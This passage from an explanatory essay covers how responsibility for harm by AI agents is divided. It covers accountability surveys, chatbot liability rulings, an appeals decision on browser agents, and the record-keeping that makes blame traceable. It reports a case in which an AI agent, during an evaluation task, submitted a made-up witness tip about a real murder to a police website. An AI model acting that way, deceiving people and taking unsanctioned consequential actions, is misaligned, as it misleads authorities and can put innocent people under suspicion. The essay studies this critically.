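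The business owner, here the head of finance, made those choices, decides how many hours people can spend on review, and gets the credit when the agent saves money. That makes the head of finance the best candidate for the duty to explain. The case is weaker if the head of finance depends on a security team's word about the credentials or inherited the agent from a predecessor.

An outsider will usually seek compensation from the deploying organisation, which has a known address, more money than any employee, and perhaps insurance. A supplier shouldn't have to find out who made the mistake before getting paid. But if only the organisation is responsible, perhaps nobody inside it will feel obliged to change the agent.

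The vendor can fix faults that customers can't reach, and it may see the same failure at 50 customers before any of them recognises a pattern. But it doesn't know what each customer has connected to the agent. It could hardly be expected to know, for example, that PocketOS had left a powerful key in an unrelated file.

Gardhouse and colleagues call this spread of responsibility the "many-hands problem", and argue that making vendors disclose information to the next company in the chain doesn't adequately solve it. One response is to divide responsibility among the parties. The deployer can answer to outsiders for the harm, then recover what it can from a vendor whose product was faulty. A named business owner can be responsible for explaining what happened, while the approver answers only for decisions they had the time and information to make.

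Large companies mostly place accountability higher than either the approver or the business owner. In its survey for the second quarter of 2026, KPMG also asked who is accountable for business decisions that AI informs or carries out:

| Who is accountable | Share |
|---|---|
| A named top executive, such as the chief information or operating officer | 34% |
| The chief executive or executive committee | 32% |
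| The leader of the business unit | 14% |
| A central AI governance or risk committee | 10% |

Two-thirds of KPMG's respondents assigned accountability to the top ranks, and only one in seven assigned it to the business unit leader, the closest match to the head of finance. The published answers add up to 90 per cent, and KPMG doesn't explain the remaining 10 per cent.

These executives and business leaders were describing formal accountability, so their answers don't show who loses their job after a mistake. A chief information officer may be accountable for thousands of decisions a day without being able to explain any of them. A third of respondents also said that people override AI outputs case by case, without formal criteria. At those companies, a reviewer who approves the wrong payment can't defend the decision by pointing to a rule.

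### Moffatt and the later rulings

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known early ruling that a company answers for its chatbot. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

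Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. The airline also pointed out that another page of its website gave the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It found that Air Canada had been negligent and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

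The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered a question, without booking a flight or moving any money. But *AI and Liability*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), describes a June 2026 case in which a German court used similar reasoning to hold Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. The court rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves" and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business.

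Air Canada and Google could not avoid liability by leaving it to the people who relied on the AI to check its output. A company whose agent emails false statements to suppliers is therefore unlikely to get much protection from a line at the bottom of the email telling them to check important information.

The law is less settled when agents take actions. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for users. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit as the first US appeals court to consider how the federal anti-hacking law applies to agents. Amazon argued that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission, and a lower court had ordered Perplexity to stop.

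The appeals court lifted that order. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), it found that the user, with the agent's help, had accessed Amazon's computers and that Perplexity had not. The decision depended on how the agent worked. The agent sent screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity, which sent back instructions, so all communication with Amazon went through the user's own computer.

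After the ruling, if a company's clerk has a browser agent collect invoices from a supplier's website, a court might treat the clerk, and so perhaps the company, as the one who accessed the site. But an agent that runs overnight on its vendor's servers may contact the website directly, and the court left open whether the vendor would then be liable. As Cooley explains, the ruling was only a preliminary assessment under two anti-hacking laws. Amazon could still bring other claims, such as breach of its terms of service.

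American regulators have also focused on the business that uses the agent. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has warned that such businesses can't abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong (PYMNTS, *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions*, 2026). This is consistent with his position two years earlier, when he opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews. He argued that the agency shouldn't penalise a developer merely because other people could use its tool to deceive (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*).

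A regulator's warning is weaker evidence of the law than a judgment, but vendors still can't assume they are safe. The FTC plans to seek testimony from executives at leading AI developers, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of senators wants both makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused.

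For most other harm, a victim in the United States would probably have to prove negligence, meaning that someone failed to take reasonable care. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether that is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. Suppose a company limits its agent's permissions, tests it and reviews its work, and the agent still harms a stranger in a way nobody predicted. The stranger may get nothing under negligence law. Making the company pay regardless of fault would compensate the stranger, but careful companies would then pay for the same accidents as careless ones.

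Juries may hold companies responsible even when an agent behaves unexpectedly. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Jorge Monroy expects that jurors may see such behaviour as foreseeable, and therefore as evidence of poor safeguards, so Monroy advises companies to document their risk controls. Companies will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected an agent's mistake as such mistakes become better known.

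### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had assigned it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The agent filled in the site's tip form as though it were a witness who recalled seeing someone matching the description near the scene.

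ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the limits that Anthropic had set. The agent was not allowed to buy anything, open or use an account, give personal data or "submit anything destructive", but the instructions did not forbid submitting forms. The model therefore had to judge whether a false witness statement was destructive. A software block on all form submissions would not have depended on that judgement.

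The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October:

| Period | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July to 28 September | 72 days | Nobody at Anthropic or the police department knew about the tip |
| 28 September to 7 October | 9 days | Anthropic knew, and the police did not |

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Most of the delay came from failing to detect it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic had begun reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving tasks it considered lower-risk until later. Checking the most dangerous tests first was sensible, but the web-page task seemed low-risk only because of its purpose, even though an agent that can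 submit forms on any website can reach the police, a court or a hospital.

A simple filter could have made after-the-fact review much faster. Software could have listed every form the agent submitted to an outside website, and a person could have looked through the list the next morning, starting with government sites. A random sample would have been less useful, because a 2 per cent sample of transcripts has only a 2 per cent chance of including one particular tip.

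The nine-day delay is harder to judge. Anthropic says it told the police as soon as it had finished its technical review. Novaknown objects that Anthropic had stopped the test on the day it found the tip, so it already knew enough to act. The objection is persuasive, because detectives didn't need to know why the model had written the statement to disregard it. Anthropic could have warned them on the first day and sent the full explanation later. If the tip had reached an investigator, an innocent person who matched the description might have spent those nine days under suspicion.

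Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the incident. The police might otherwise never have known about it, since they found the submission in their records only after the company contacted them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic also told the White House and each of the other government agencies affected by similar incidents.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal. That was true in Philadelphia because of a spam filter, but the police department argued that its own safeguards did not make the false statement any less serious.

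The four kinds of responsibility are easier to separate here than in most incidents. Anthropic had nearly all the power to prevent the tip, because it chose the model, the task, the limits and the websites. It was also responsible for explaining what happened, and the police blamed the company, not an employee. Nobody had to approve the form before the agent submitted it, so there was no approver to take the blame as a crumple zone.

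Legal liability is the least clear kind of responsibility. In Pennsylvania, it is a crime for a person to knowingly give police false information. The model isn't a legal person, and nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip. Zweifel-Keegan notes a similar gap between consumer protection law, which covers what a company's agents do, and criminal hacking law, which may not extend as far.

### Records that make responsibility traceable

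A company can't assign responsibility fairly if it has to reconstruct events from memory. For the €6,400 payment, it would need four kinds of record.

A supervised agent needs a named person as its current owner. "The finance department" isn't enough, because a supplier with a complaint or an engineer with a warning needs to reach a particular person. The company should update the name when that person leaves, and appoint a deputy who can stop the agent at night.

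Permissions need a version history that records the date of each change and who approved it. Suppose someone raised an agent's payment limit from €5,000 to €10,000 on 3 March, and the agent made a payment between those amounts without approval. If it paid on 2 March, the software failed to enforce the limit. If it paid on 4 March, the agent acted within its authority, and whoever raised the limit has to explain why. The history should also cover the model, the standing instructions and the escalation triggers, since a change to any of them could have caused the mistake.

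The action logs that the company would need for a claim against the vendor are useful here too, provided the agent can't edit or delete them. They can show what the agent did, but they are less reliable evidence of why it did it. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic could recover the exact words of the tip but could say only that the model appeared to have been producing example content.

Companies are most likely to neglect the fourth record, which is what the reviewer saw. A log entry reading "approved by finance manager, 09:14" makes the manager look fully responsible. The company should save the approval screen as it appeared, along with a list of the documents the manager opened. If the screen showed "matched" and hid the supplier's name, the record will show that the manager had little chance of catching the mistake.

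Detailed records of reviewers can also make it easier to blame them unfairly. An investigator who sees that a manager spent six seconds on a request may conclude that the manager was careless. The record should therefore include how many requests were waiting and how much time the company allowed for them. If the manager had two hours to clear 400 requests, the head of finance has more to explain than the manager does.

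Finally, companies have to keep the records for longer than it takes to notice a problem. Anthropic found the false tip after 72 days because it still had the transcript. A company that deleted its agent's logs after 30 days would have had no transcript to check.
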